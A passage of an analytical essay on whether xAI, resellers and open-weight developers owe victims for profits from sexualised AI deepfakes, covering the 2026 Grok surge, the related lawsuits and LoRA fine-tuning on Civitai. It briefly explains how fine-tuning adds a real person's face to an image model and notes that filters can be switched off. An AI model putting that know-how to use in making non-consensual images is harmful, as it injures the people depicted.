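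CCDH's estimate of 23,000 sexualised images of children is less certain, since it comes from 101 images in the sample. Even if CCDH judged them all correctly, sampling error means the true number could be between about 19,000 and 28,000. Age is also hard to judge from a picture. *Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026) examined 20,000 images from the last week of December and the first day of January, and found that 2% showed people who appeared to be 18 or younger. That is four times CCDH's rate, but it includes 18-year-olds and doesn't separate sexual images from others.

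None of these researchers could tell who had consented. Some women may have asked for pictures of themselves, and Musk's picture of himself in a bikini would count as sexualised under CCDH's definition. The number of wrongful images posted on X is therefore smaller than the totals by some unknown amount. But the totals also leave out images people made privately in the Grok app.

Grok probably led users to make sexualised images they wouldn't otherwise have made. An opponent of compensation might argue that it changed only where they made them, since they could have done so elsewhere. But users posted well over a million of these images in nine days. Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest forums for fake sexual images of real people, held 43,000 videos at its peak in 2023, according to research that Conger and colleagues cite. Videos and still images aren't strictly comparable, but it is hard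 to believe that these users would otherwise have gone to the trouble of using a specialist site.

### Did the company gain?

The *Complaint* (2026) in the City of Baltimore's lawsuit against xAI, X and SpaceX cites record engagement on X as a sign that the companies profited. This refers to a post of 6 January by Nikita Bier, X's head of product, who wrote that a surge of traffic over four days had produced the highest engagement in the company's history. Bier did not mention the images, and people had another obvious reason to be on X, because US forces had captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January. Indicator's account of the images also mentions an immigration agent's killing of Renée Good in Minneapolis, which happened the day after Bier's post but may have raised traffic later in the month.

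Grok's 4.4 million images were also only about 0.14% of the posts on X over those nine days. That estimate assumes about 350 million posts a day, a figure from SpaceX's share prospectus that Social Media Today reported. Arguments about the images must have brought in much more traffic than the images did, but nobody outside the company can say how much. According to the same prospectus, X had 520 million users in December and 550 million in March, but it doesn't show when or why the number rose.

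Downloads of the Grok app are better evidence. They rose from about 500,000 a day in late December to nearly a million in early January (Kantrowitz 2026). The research firm Sensor Tower found that average daily downloads between 1 and 19 January were 72% higher than in the same part of December, according to The Washington Post's *Elon Musk's xAI mission tried to boost users*. AppMagic, another research firm, counted more than 20 million downloads in January and about 8.3 million in April, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by Social Media Today. The end of the publicity may explain this fall better than xAI's January restrictions on the misuse, because those applied to X and these are downloads of the separate app. If the publicity came from the misuse, the downloads it produced were still a gain from misuse.

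Grok's market share was already rising. Reuters' *Musk's AI chatbot Grok gains US market share amid sexualized images backlash* (2026) reports that, by one measure from the research firm Apptopia, Grok's share of US chatbot use rose from 1.9% in January 2025 to 14% in December, and then to 17.8% in January 2026. It gained an average of 1.1 percentage points a month in 2025, then 3.8 points in a single month. Had the earlier trend continued, its share would have reached about 15%, nearly three points less than it did. Some of that extra growth probably came from people who liked the new image tools and harmed nobody with them. Apptopia's *Gen AI Chatbots* (2026) gives a smaller share of daily users, 15.2%, but a similar jump from December.

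Any revenue from the images is harder to trace. Subscription revenue from X and Grok reportedly rose by $177 million in the first quarter of 2026, nearly half as much as in the whole of 2025, according to Digital Applied (2026). But The Innovation Attorney points out that the prospectus doesn't separate Grok subscriptions from the rest, and people subscribe to X for many reasons. SpaceX's whole AI unit, which includes X, took in $818 million that quarter, about a third less than Twitter alone took in just before Musk bought it, according to Axios' *SpaceX not the behemoth everyone thought* (2026).

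Even a substantial gain from misuse might not show up in such figures. Suppose 50,000 people subscribed at $8 a month to keep making abusive images. They would have paid $400,000 in the first month, about 0.15% of the AI unit's average monthly revenue.

The company also had costs. By December it had set aside $530 million for possible litigation losses, partly because of complaints about Grok's sexualised images, according to *SpaceX Listed Grok's 'Spicy' Mode as a Risk in Its IPO Filing*. The reserve also covers other disputes, so most of it may be unrelated to the images. SpaceX also warned investors that it could lose access to some markets because of government investigations, Satter, Wang and Dastin reported. Advertising on X was shrinking, but Digital Applied's figures do not connect the decline to Grok, and there is no good estimate of how many advertisers, if any, left over the images.

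On this evidence, the misuse probably brought xAI some users and a little subscription money, but may still have left the company worse off overall. If so, xAI might owe nothing as a beneficiary under Butt's net-gain limit, though on Barry and Kirby's view it would still owe something for the subscriptions. Deducting legal costs also seems odd, because a company that could subtract them from what it gained by a wrong would owe its victims less the more it spent fighting their lawsuits.

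### What Baltimore, Virginia and Oregon allege

Baltimore sued on 24 March 2026 under a city ordinance against unfair and deceptive trade practices. The city alleges that the companies told consumers they prohibited sexual deepfakes while Grok was producing them in enormous numbers. It also lists practices it considers unfair in themselves, including charging for "Grok's most dangerous image-generation capabilities" after the companies knew about the abuse. In the body of the complaint, the city asks for disgorgement, restitution, penalties and changes to the product. The list of requests at the end includes only penalties, court orders and "such other relief" as may be appropriate, so it's unclear how hard the city will press to recover the companies' gains.

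On 23 November 2026, Virginia and Oregon became the first US states to sue over these images, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Virginia and Oregon sue Musk's SpaceX over Grok's sexual deepfakes*. Virginia alleges that the companies removed industry-standard safeguards to push a "lagging product" to tens of millions of new users. It says the paywall "simply made that generation profitable", according to OPB's *Sexual images from Elon Musk's AI chatbot harmed consumers* (2026). The Virginia Attorney General's *Attorneys General Jones and Rayfield File Suit Against SpaceX* accuses xAI of letting Grok's creators "sideline consent to turn a profit".

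*Two states are suing Musk's AI companies over Grok's image generation* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that both states want the companies to return the gains tied to any violations. They also want penalties, which under state law can reach $2,500 for each wilful violation in Virginia and $25,000 in Oregon. If each court found 1,000 such violations, the maximum would be $2.5 million in Virginia and $25 million in Oregon. These penalties are neither disgorgement nor repair, because the maximum depends on the number of violations and not on what the companies earned or what the women suffered.

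The deception claims don't fit the gains from misuse very well. Virginia argues that people relied on false assurances about safety, so it can most easily claim money from those who believed them. A man who subscribed to make fake nude pictures of a colleague wasn't deceived about anything that mattered to him. Oregon's further argument, that offering Grok without adequate safeguards was an unconscionable practice, would cover his subscription more naturally. Baltimore's objection to the paywall would cover it too.

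Money from Virginia's suit would not necessarily go to the women in the pictures. The state asks for restitution for consumers, and its attorney general says the suit is for the millions of Virginians with accounts on X. A woman whose photograph someone else uploaded may not have an account. Adult women have brought a class action against xAI, and teenagers in Tennessee are suing over an app that licensed xAI's model. The people depicted are the claimants in these suits, as they would be under the victim-centred version of the beneficiary pays principle.

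X's safety team replied to the states that X and Grok prohibit sexual content involving minors and explicit images of real people who haven't consented. It blamed users who deliberately bypassed the safeguards, and said the company had strengthened its protections and works with the police. The company took the same position in January, when, according to TechSpot, a spokesperson told reporters that people who used Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as people who upload it. Popular AI described the states' allegations as still unresolved on 2 December 2026.

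The reply is more plausible for some images than for others. *Undressed Images Spur Regulators* reports that Grok usually refused to produce nudity on X but complied with requests to put people in revealing clothes. People who obtained fully nude pictures there may well have had to bypass a safeguard. But most of the images that CCDH and the Times counted seem to have needed no evasion, and the company described its 14 January measures as a way to stop edits that put people in revealing clothes. CCDH estimated 23,000 sexualised images of children, a category that includes children in swimwear or underwear. This may explain how Musk could write that he knew of "literally zero" naked underage images, as Sherwood News reported.

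### Was xAI an innocent beneficiary?

Unlike Fullinwider's homeowner, who did nothing to get his driveway repaired, xAI built the tool, ran it on its own computers and published the results from its own account on its own network. Baltimore goes further and argues that Grok created the images, because users gave it only brief requests and the model supplied the rest. If a court agreed, much of this would no longer be third-party misuse, since the company would have made the images at its customers' request. Baltimore's argument seems too strong, because Grok would not have produced a picture of a particular woman undressed unless a user had chosen her. However, xAI did more than supply a tool, because it also published the images, like a shop that prints a customer's libellous poster and then puts it up in its own window.

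The evidence that xAI encouraged the misuse is mixed. Baltimore treats Musk's bikini post as marketing for the feature, but he was joking about himself and could consent to the picture. Conger and colleagues date the surge in interest to the day of his post, but X had released the editing feature only two days before, so some of the surge would probably have happened anyway. xAI's general marketing is stronger evidence. Virginia notes that the company promoted Grok from the start as willing to answer "spicy questions" that most other systems reject. After the surge, several US attorneys general wrote to xAI that the ability to create non-consensual images "appears to be a feature, not a bug" (Maryland Attorney General, *Attorney General Brown Demands Action from xAI*).

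Reporting also suggests why the safeguards were weak. The Washington Post reported that xAI had loosened its controls on sexual content in an effort to raise usage. In *Inside Grok's pivot to porn*, Dodds recounts former employees' allegations that the scandals followed directly from Musk's wish to dominate the market for sexual AI. Musk replied that hostile users sometimes make Grok do something unexpected and that the company then fixes the fault at once. Former employees can have grudges, but the dates give their account some support. xAI took about two weeks from the start of the surge to announce a block on these edits. A safeguard that engineers can add in two weeks under pressure could presumably have been ready at the launch, especially since the Consumer Federation of America had warned of the danger four months earlier. In *Chatbot-driven sexual abuse?*, Fedorczyk argues for the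 same reason that developers should build in such safeguards from the start.

If these allegations are true, xAI has a fault-based duty to the women, regardless of the beneficiary pays principle. It may then have to repair the harm, however little it earned. Fault is therefore a much better basis for a claim by a woman who lost a job because of a fake picture, since a claim based on xAI's benefit would be limited to a share of a user's monthly subscription.

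The gain may still matter as evidence of fault. A company that leaves out a safeguard because permissiveness attracts customers has chosen to put other people at risk for its own advantage. Virginia alleges such a choice when it says that weak safeguards were "not a failure but a feature". Most people would blame that company more than one that carelessly forgot the safeguard, even if both companies' tools produced the same number of images.

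If a court instead accepted xAI's account and found that its safeguards in December were reasonable, the company would resemble an innocent beneficiary until it learned what users were doing. Up to that point it would have received mostly attention, because the feature on X was free. Attention cannot be handed back, just as the Harvard education in Goodin and Barry's case cannot. Estimating its cash value would require guessing how many of January's new users came because of the abuse and how many of them stayed.

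### Charging for a feature after the abuse was known

The paywall makes it much harder to describe xAI as innocent. By 8 January, women had been complaining publicly for days, and several governments were investigating. Baltimore says xAI knew by 2 January, citing admissions of "lapses in safeguards" posted by Grok's account. These posts aren't strong evidence, because Grok writes replies automatically, and one of the posts the city quotes ends with a count of its own characters. But xAI almost certainly knew about the problem when it restricted the feature in response.

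From about that date, according to Baltimore, a user without a subscription who asked Grok to undress someone received a message saying that image editing was for paying subscribers, with a link to subscribe. The message was worded generally, and people who wanted to make harmless edits presumably saw it too. Even so, the company was offering to sell people the tool when they tried to misuse it.

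In the company's favour, Conger and colleagues found that the paywall significantly cut the number of images, which reduced the harm. Paying users are also easier to identify, which may discourage them from breaking the law. A company in a crisis may also reasonably use whatever restriction it can introduce fastest. Judged only by its effect on potential victims, the paywall was better than leaving the feature free.

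But the company could have achieved this reduction without new revenue. It could have limited editing to people who had subscribed before 8 January, left out the link, or returned the first month's fee to everyone who joined that week. The first option would have reduced the number of images at least as much. Similarly, a pub owner who learns that customers are holding dog fights in his back room and starts charging for entry may reduce the number of fights, but he now makes money from each one.

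Pasternak's argument about voluntary beneficiaries applies here more clearly than in most cases of AI misuse. Like the company that contracts with the abusive factory, xAI knew how people were using the feature when it started to charge for it, so it could owe the victims more than it received. The free Grok app was also xAI's product, and xAI could have restricted it at the same time, so the fact that the same users could have gone there instead is no defence.

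If the 14 January block worked, a new subscription allowed this kind of abuse on X for only about six days. Some people who subscribed that week wanted other features, and some who wanted to abuse the tool had subscribed months before. The sum may therefore be small, perhaps a few hundred thousand dollars on the invented figures above, but it is the part of xAI's gain most clearly connected to known misuse. If xAI kept its records, it can tell who subscribed that week and what they then asked Grok to make.

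The block on 14 January was a better disavowal than the paywall because it also took the feature away from paying customers, some of whom the company risked losing. However, it did not cover Grok's app and website, where people could still make sexual images in private. Those who wanted to continue could switch to these products, and the company could still count them as users.

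## Resellers: the app that licensed xAI's model

When xAI put image editing on X behind a paywall, it sold the tool directly to people who might misuse it. Three teenagers from Tennessee say it also profited from misuse through a reseller, and they filed a class action in federal court in San José, California, on 16 March 2026.

*Class Action Complaint* (2026), by Lieff Cabraser, the law firm leading the case, alleges that a man whom one of the girls trusted collected ordinary photographs of them, including a yearbook portrait, and used a phone app to turn the photographs into sexual images. That girl found out in December 2025 through an anonymous Instagram message, and police arrested him later that month. The complaint says he made similar images of at least 18 other girls and traded his files on Telegram for images of other children. Huo (2026) reported in *Tennessee teens sue Elon Musk's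 xAI over AI-generated child sexual abuse material* that he didn't use Grok or X himself. But police allegedly told one girl's mother that the app ran on xAI's technology.

The plaintiffs have since changed this account. In July 2026 they added a second defendant, Stability AI, which develops the open-weight Stable Diffusion image models. In their amended complaint, they say the app "relied on Stability AI's image-producing tools", according to Michigan Public's *Class action suit against AI makers over deepfake child sexual abuse material* (2026). An app can use several models, so both versions could be true. However, Lieff Cabraser now proposes one class for people whose images were altered with Grok and another for those whose images were altered with apps built on Stability AI's models. This suggests the firm mainly blames Stability AI for the Tennessee images. If that is right, xAI may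 have earned nothing from them. The original allegations are still a useful test case because xAI does sell other companies' apps access to its image models. The rest of this discussion mostly supposes that this app was one of xAI's customers.

### From the app's customer to xAI

According to the original complaint, customers pay the app for a subscription, the app pays xAI for access to Grok, and xAI's computers make the images. xAI keeps the model on its own servers because a rival could otherwise copy it.

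The complaint makes most of these claims "on information and belief", a phrase lawyers use for what their clients believe but cannot yet prove. It doesn't name the app, give a price, or say whether the man paid for a subscription. It cites xAI's 28 January 2026 launch of an image and video service for other businesses as evidence that xAI sells to apps. But the man had been arrested about a month before the launch, so any arrangement the app had with xAI must have started earlier.

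Each party would have seen a different part of the abuse. The app presumably had the man's account details, the photographs he uploaded and the images he received. xAI could have examined the photographs, requests and results on its servers, but it probably couldn't have identified him. Neither company would have seen him trading the images elsewhere. The girls had the most reason to object, but they knew nothing about it until a stranger told one of them.

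The plaintiffs say xAI wanted this separation, and call the app a "cut-out or middleman" that let xAI profit from abuse while shielding itself from liability. They cite no internal message or contract to support this, and companies have ordinary reasons to sell through apps, such as reaching customers they would otherwise have to find themselves. But a company can benefit from not knowing who its customers' customers are, even if it didn't choose the arrangement for that reason.

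### xAI's response and the state of the case

xAI did not answer requests for comment when the suit began. Loller (2026), in *Three Tennessee teenagers are suing Elon Musk’s xAI*, instead quoted the company's post of 14 January, which promised "zero tolerance for any forms of child sexual exploitation" and described action against accounts on X. That policy wouldn't obviously reach a man using somebody else's app. In April, AI Law Wiki's *Doe v XAI Grok CSAM Class Action 2026* (2026) had found no formal answer from xAI and no request to dismiss the case.

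The July amendment added two plaintiffs, from Wyoming and Wisconsin, who say men they knew used Grok itself to make abuse images of them. xAI again did not comment. Stability AI rejected any suggestion that safety was not a priority and said it had "implemented robust safeguards", Michigan Public reported.

xAI's behaviour in other cases suggests that it will blame the users. In July it sued a South Carolina man for allegedly making child abuse material with Grok, the first such suit, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *xAI’s first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible*. In a separate San José case about Grok images, it asked for a pause and a transfer to Texas, arguing that three of the four plaintiffs had accepted terms requiring them to sue there, as KQED's *Elon Musk’s AI Company Asks San José to Halt Lawsuit* explains. The judge refused both requests, according to Law360's *Grok-Maker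 Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred*. Such terms would be even less use against the victims of a reseller's customers, who may never have agreed to anything with the developer.

### What the trafficking statute requires

Quartz's *Three Tennessee teenagers sued xAI* reports that the Tennessee suit originally had 13 counts, including negligence, defective design and the production of child abuse images. The count closest to the beneficiary pays principle relies on the Trafficking Victims Protection Act. Since 2008, this federal law has let victims sue not only traffickers but also anyone who "knowingly benefits" from participating in a venture that the person knew or should have known had engaged in trafficking. The benefit can be money or anything else of value.

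A victim who sues a company as a beneficiary must therefore establish four things:

1. Someone committed an act of trafficking, as the statute defines it.
2. The company knowingly received a benefit.
3. The benefit came from participating in a venture.
4. The company knew, or should have known, that the venture had engaged in trafficking.

Because the last requirement includes the words "should have known", a company can be liable if it overlooked what a reasonable company would have noticed. The related criminal offence applies only if the beneficiary knowingly assists the trafficking.

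The most favourable ruling for the plaintiffs is *G.G. v. Salesforce*, a 2023 decision by the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court in Chicago. A trafficker had advertised G.G., a 13-year-old runaway, on Backpage, a classified ads website. She and her mother sued Salesforce, which sold customer-management software to Backpage. Salesforce did not publish the advertisements and had presumably never heard of G.G. A lower court dismissed the suit.

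The appeals court revived the case, with one judge dissenting. It held that Salesforce's revenue from its contracts with Backpage was a sufficient benefit, so G.G. didn't have to trace any of that money to her own abuse. The court also found that she had adequately alleged participation, because she claimed that Salesforce had tailored its software to Backpage and advised it for years on how to grow. Officials had publicly accused Backpage of enabling trafficking long before, and the court held that Salesforce didn't need to know about G.G. in particular. The ruling established only that her allegations, if proven, would support a claim.

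Courts have required more of plaintiffs in some hotel cases. In *Doe v. Red Roof Inns* (2021), women trafficked at hotels near Atlanta sued the hotel brands, which took a share of the room revenue but left daily operations to franchisees. The Eleventh Circuit, another federal appeals court, read "participation in a venture" as taking part in a common undertaking that involves risk and potential profit. Collecting royalties and noticing signs of trafficking did not meet that definition. The brands also had to have known, or had reason to know, that the undertaking violated the law with respect to the particular woman suing.

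*Does v. Reddit* (2022) matters most in San José because the Ninth Circuit decided it, and that court's decisions bind federal courts in California. Victims and parents sued Reddit over sexual images of children that users had posted. Reddit relied on Section 230, a US law that generally protects online services from liability for other people's content. Congress has made an exception for some trafficking claims, but the court held that it applies only if the website's own conduct amounts to the crime. Reddit had allegedly earned advertising revenue from the forums and been slow to remove images. The court thought this amounted to ignoring the crime rather than knowingly taking part in it.

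### Do the allegations fit?

Benefit would be the easiest element to establish. If the app paid xAI for each image, abuse was tied much more closely to revenue than in *Reddit*, where advertisers paid for space on pages that users visited for many reasons. The tie was also closer than in *Salesforce*, where Backpage paid for software that helped run its whole business. A flat monthly licence fee would weaken the connection, since xAI would have earned the same if the man had never opened the app. The plaintiffs would need the contract to find out how xAI charged.

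It is harder to say whether xAI participated in a venture, partly because the complaint is vague about what the venture was, and at one point seems to mean xAI's customers in general. If the venture was the man's trade in images, xAI had no dealings with him and could hardly have been his partner in a common undertaking. If it was the app's business, xAI looks more like Salesforce, and it did more than Salesforce in that its computers made the images. But those computers would have responded automatically to any paying app. G.G. alleged that Salesforce gave years of personal advice and support, whereas the Tennessee plaintiffs describe nothing comparable between xAI and the app.

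A lot therefore depends on the kind of app. If it advertised itself as a way to undress classmates, it would resemble Backpage, whose notoriety made it hard for suppliers to claim ignorance. If it was a general photo editor that one man abused, xAI would more closely resemble the hotel brands in *Red Roof*, which took money from a mostly legitimate business without meeting the wrongdoer.

The dates make it difficult to prove what xAI knew. Much of the complaint's evidence comes from the surge of Grok images on X, which took off on 31 December, after the man's arrest. But Musk and xAI had been promoting "spicy" content since the summer, and in November the company published instructions telling Grok that "teenage" or "girl" did "not necessarily imply underage". That instruction could be innocent, since an 18-year-old is a teenager, but it was risky to give to a tool known for sexual material.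 The plaintiffs also argue that an image model allowed to depict naked adults can't be reliably prevented from depicting naked children. This evidence supports the claim that xAI should have foreseen abuse by someone, but it doesn't show that xAI should have known about this particular app.

The biggest obstacle may be showing that trafficking occurred. When the victim is a child, the statute covers people who recruit, entice or obtain the child for a commercial sex act, meaning a sex act for which someone gives or receives something of value. The man's trades might count as an exchange of value, but no girl took part in a sex act, because he altered photographs. The complaint argues that producing and distributing the images was itself the commercial sex act. Courts have sometimes accepted similar reasoning when someone filmed the actual abuse of a child, but applying it to altered photographs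 would extend it considerably. The claim could therefore fail even if xAI knowingly profited from the images.

The plaintiffs have another route under Masha's Law, which lets victims of child abuse images claim their actual losses or a fixed $150,000, but they would have to prove knowledge there too. In October 2025, a judge dismissed most of a suit against Apple over such images on its devices and cloud services, partly because the plaintiffs in that case hadn't shown that Apple "knowingly received or distributed" them, according to MLex's *Apple wins dismissal of US claims that it knowingly abetted CSAM* (2025). The judge found other claims barred by Section 230. xAI's position differs from Apple's because its servers allegedly produced new images, while Apple's services carried images that users already had.

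That difference might deprive xAI of Section 230's protection. Section 230 covers only content that someone else provides, and the plaintiffs call each image "the model's own creation". If the court agreed with them, the stricter test from *Reddit* would no longer apply, and they could rely on what xAI should have known. But xAI's claim to protection is stronger the more it can attribute the images to users, as it does in its suit against the South Carolina man.

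### What benefit does in the statute, and what it doesn't

Unlike the beneficiary pays principle, the statute applies only to those who took part in a venture with the wrongdoer, so it gives victims no claim against Fullinwider's homeowner or the islander with the extra crop. A developer that received the app's fees with no reason to suspect abuse would also owe nothing under the statute, even after learning where the money came from. Under Butt's rule, it could still owe its net gain.

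A company that meets all the requirements can owe far more than it gained, because the statute provides for damages. Suppose a developer charges apps 5 cents an image. One of the plaintiffs who joined in July says her stepfather used Grok directly to make about 7,000 images of her. If he had made them through an app, the developer would have received about $350, compared with the $150,000 available under Masha's Law. Under Pasternak's view of voluntary beneficiaries, a company can also owe more than it gained.

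Benefit still affects who is liable. If two developers knowingly help the same abusive app, but one charges for access and the other gets nothing of value, victims can use this provision only against the first. That seems arbitrary if what matters is the help, since the girls are no better off when a developer supplies the tool for free. The best justification is probably that a company that is paid for each abusive image has a financial reason to let the abuse continue, and a law can sensibly try to remove that reason. Baehr-Jones, another of the plaintiffs' lawyers, described a similar aim to Huo, saying she wanted it not to "make any business sense anymore" to allow sexual content.

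Two of the other claims are directly about xAI's gains. The original complaint asked the court to make xAI give up revenue under California's unfair competition law. But the state's supreme court ruled in *Korea Supply v. Lockheed Martin* (2003) that private claimants can use this law only to recover money or property in which they have an ownership interest. The girls never paid xAI, so they would probably get nothing under this law. California's right of publicity statute is more promising in principle, because it lets people claim profits from the unauthorised commercial use of their likeness. That is close to Bazargan-Forward's idea that victims have a claim to the value others extract from them. But the plaintiffs would have to show that xAI itself knowingly used their likenesses, even though the man chose the photographs.

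### An ordinary sale or a continuing partnership

xAI could reply that it only sold computing. A power company doesn't join a burglar's business by supplying electricity to his house, even though it profits from every hour he spends planning there. A fee for each image seems just as ordinary. The developer charges every app the same rate, has no share in what the app earns from its customers, and provides a service of equal value in return. The US Supreme Court reasoned similarly about a terrorism law in *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), when it held that social media companies had not aided a terrorist attack merely by offering the group behind it the same services as everyone else.

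This objection is convincing when the seller has no particular reason for suspicion, but it is much weaker when the seller learns what a customer is doing and carries on. In *Ricchio v. McLean* (2017), a federal appeals court in Boston allowed a woman to sue the owners of a motel where a man had held her captive. Renting a room is as ordinary as selling electricity, but she alleged that the owners had dealt with the man before, that one of them high-fived him while talking about "getting this thing going again", and that they ignored her obvious distress. The court could infer from these allegations that the owners were his associates as well as his landlords.

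A developer rarely deals so personally with the people who misuse its model. It is more like a laboratory that used to print holiday photographs for chemists' shops. The films arrived in envelopes marked with the shop's name, machines printed them, and the laboratory was paid for each roll. If it had printed a roll of abusive pictures without anyone noticing, it would not have been a partner in the abuse. If a technician had noticed the pictures, the laboratory couldn't have named the customer, but it could have called the police, asked the shop who he was, and refused the shop's films if the shop would not help. If it had just kept printing, it would have been knowingly selling to an abuser, even though his orders came through the shop.

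Suppose an app pays a developer $5,000 a month, of which $100 comes from abusive images. In March the developer finds some of these images and asks the app to block the users who made them. The app does nothing, but the developer keeps serving it until the end of June. By Butt and Pasternak's reasoning, the developer would owe at most its net gain from the abusive images sold before it found out, but it could owe more than the $300 it received from such images from April through June. The other $4,900 a month came from customers who did nothing wrong, so it would be unfair to treat that money as the proceeds of abuse. If the app existed mainly to make abusive images, nearly all the money would come from abuse, and innocent customers would not give the developer a reason to keep serving the app.

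A rule that applied only once a developer had found abuse would reward developers for not looking. The "should have known" standard removes some of that reward and agrees with Goodin and Barry's requirement that beneficiaries investigate their gains. Reasonable steps for a developer that sells through apps could include asking what an app is for, checking images before sending them back, and requiring the app to attach a code for each user. Such checks cost money and expose innocent people's pictures to more scrutiny. They seem justified for sexual images made from real photographs, where the harm is severe and software can examine every result, but less so for an app that corrects spelling.

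The July allegations suggest that developers should also have to help investigators. xAI reported the Wyoming plaintiff's stepfather to the US clearing house for child exploitation reports in February 2026. CyberScoop's *Deepfake CSAM lawsuit against xAI, Grok expands* reports that, according to the amended complaint, xAI sent only the original photograph and didn't respond when police asked for the generated images and the stepfather's internet address. He was using Grok directly, so xAI presumably had this information. When an abuser uses a reseller's app, the reseller may be the only company that knows who he is. A developer can address this by requiring apps that use its model to keep such records and give them to police who lawfully request them. Since the developer writes the contract, if it never asked the app to identify abusers, it can hardly use the app's failure to do so as an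 excuse.

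## Fine-tuners: altered versions of open-weight image models

The lawsuit over the Tennessee images now names Stability AI as well as xAI, according to a July 2026 NPR story published by KRCU Public Radio. If the app's makers ran a downloaded copy of Stability AI's Stable Diffusion on their own computers, they may never have paid Stability AI anything, and the company would have had no requests to check and no account to close. Much sexual abuse with AI images involves downloaded models like this, usually after someone has altered them. The original developers collect no fee from this use, so it is less obvious that they have gained anything they could owe.

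### Adapting a model to one person

Developers train a model like Stable Diffusion by adding random noise to captioned pictures and having the model learn to remove it. The finished model can turn pure noise into a picture that fits a description. It can draw people in general and some celebrities in particular, but its training pictures don't include most private individuals. A fine-tuner can add one by training the model further on photographs of that person, labelled with a name. The model then links the name to the face, and can combine the face with anything else it can draw, including naked bodies if the original training pictures included them.

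Most fine-tuners use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original parameters alone and trains a small addition to them. If W is one of the model's grids of numbers, with d rows and k columns, the altered model uses

W′ = W + BA

where B has d rows and r columns, A has r rows and k columns, and r is small. Suppose d and k are both 4,000 and r is 16. W then has 16 million numbers, while A and B have 128,000 between them, less than 1% as many. Training is therefore quick, and the result is a small file that other people can add to their own copies of the model. Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025), in *Deepfakes on Demand*, found fine-tuners who had used as few as 20 photographs, and a tutorial that promised to finish the job in 15 minutes.

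The developer does not see what people do with a downloaded model. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that users can switch off a filter supplied with a downloadable model. The developer also cannot withdraw copies that people have already downloaded. When outside testers found that an April 2025 update of GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, OpenAI returned to the previous version. It could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight language model that people were downloading more than three million times a month.

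A developer's main opportunities to limit misuse come before release. It can remove sexual pictures from the training data, try to make the model resist harmful fine-tuning, or give people limited access first and watch what they do. Casper and colleagues think enough fine-tuning can undo any safeguard, so these precautions can only make misuse take more work.

### What the Oxford researchers counted

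Hawkins and his colleagues at the Oxford Internet Institute set out to count the publicly available altered models, or variants, of this kind. They began with Civitai, a site where people share image models, and collected every variant whose uploader had tagged it "Celebrity". They found 34,439, which users had downloaded 14.9 million times since the site opened in November 2022. Not all the people depicted were celebrities, and one was an Instagram user with fewer than 10,000 followers. About 2,800 people had uploaded the variants, and one of them had uploaded 975.

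The researchers then labelled 15,349 variants of Stable Diffusion and Flux by hand, leaving out those with very few downloads. Flux is an image model that the German company Black Forest Labs released in August 2024. The sample came from both Civitai and Hugging Face, a larger site that hosts many kinds of AI models. Real people were the subject of 29% of the Flux variants and 7% of the Stable Diffusion variants. Of the roughly 2,080 variants that depicted real people, 96% depicted women.

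Finally, the researchers read the sites' rules. Hugging Face prohibited content published without the consent of the people in it. Civitai prohibited suggestive pictures of real people on the site but allowed models that could make them, so an uploader could comply by advertising such a variant with a picture that wasn't suggestive.

These figures measure how easily people could get the tools, not how much abuse they committed. For ethical reasons the researchers generated no images, and they couldn't see what people did with a variant after downloading it. Someone may have downloaded fifty variants and never used them, or made thousands of abusive pictures with one. Only 14.5% of the "Celebrity" variants also had the tag "sexy", and fewer than 1% had "nude" or "nsfw", though uploaders had reason to avoid such tags. People who want to humiliate a classmate also have little reason to publish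 the variant they use, so the count probably leaves out many victims who are private individuals.

### The site that hosts the variants

*A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer, 2026) examines Civitai's "bounties", in which users offer payment for a particular picture or model. It covers 4,847 bounties posted between October 2023 and January 2025, most of which asked for LoRAs. Of these bounties, 323 were for depictions of real people, and 289 of those were of women. Only 24 of the 323 were openly sexual, but a LoRA ordered with a respectable description can later be used to make sexual pictures. Civitai banned bounties for real people in August 2024, but Ghosh and colleagues still found some on the site long afterwards.

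Unlike a developer that gives its model away, Civitai could earn directly from such requests, because users pay for bounties in Buzz, a currency that Civitai sells at 1,000 to the dollar. But the amounts were small. The average bounty paid about $6, so the 323 for real people probably paid less than $2,000 in total. Hawkins and colleagues put the tips for "Celebrity" variants at about $1,500. Civitai would have earned nothing from the payments some users made to each other privately. The traffic was probably worth more. Civitai had 12 to 13 million visitors a month in late 2024 and had raised over $5 million from investors, including the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz.

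Civitai also knew more than the developers did, because the variants usually had the subject's name in the title. It could delete them as well. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that Civitai banned them altogether in May 2025, after new regulations and pressure from payment companies. Butt's and Pasternak's arguments therefore apply more clearly to Civitai than to Stability AI or Black Forest Labs, since Civitai kept earning from these files when it could have identified and removed them.

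Other businesses also gain from this misuse. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) identifies eleven kinds of technology that help people make, spread or sell fake intimate images, from training datasets to payment processors. When a customer pays for an undressing app built on a free model, the payment processor may take a share of the price even though the model's developer receives nothing.

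### What a developer gains from a free model

A company that gives a model away usually hopes to profit from it indirectly. Users write guides and build tools for it, which attract more users, and its popularity impresses investors and helps to sell paid versions. Stability AI announced $101 million of funding in October 2022, two months after it released Stable Diffusion. Black Forest Labs let people download some versions of Flux but kept the most capable one for paying customers. It also sells businesses licences to use one of the free downloadable versions commercially.

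Misuse can explain only part of this popularity. In the sample that Hawkins and colleagues labelled, variants depicting real people accounted for 21% of the downloads of Flux variants on Civitai, but only about 3% on Hugging Face. Some of these downloads were presumably harmless, and some of the downloaders would have used Flux for other things anyway.

The best evidence that a permissive model attracts users comes from Stability AI's attempt to be stricter. It trained the first versions of Stable Diffusion on web pictures that included pornography and images of child abuse. For version 2.0, released in November 2022, it filtered adult material out of the training data. Users complained that the model was bad at depicting nudity, celebrities and artists' styles. Kamachee and colleagues counted 37,075 variants of version 1 on Civitai with a sexual tag, but only 186 of version 2. They think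 Stability AI then gave in and returned to training on sexual pictures with its next major model, SDXL, which had 19,015 such variants. The company's technical report on SDXL doesn't discuss this.

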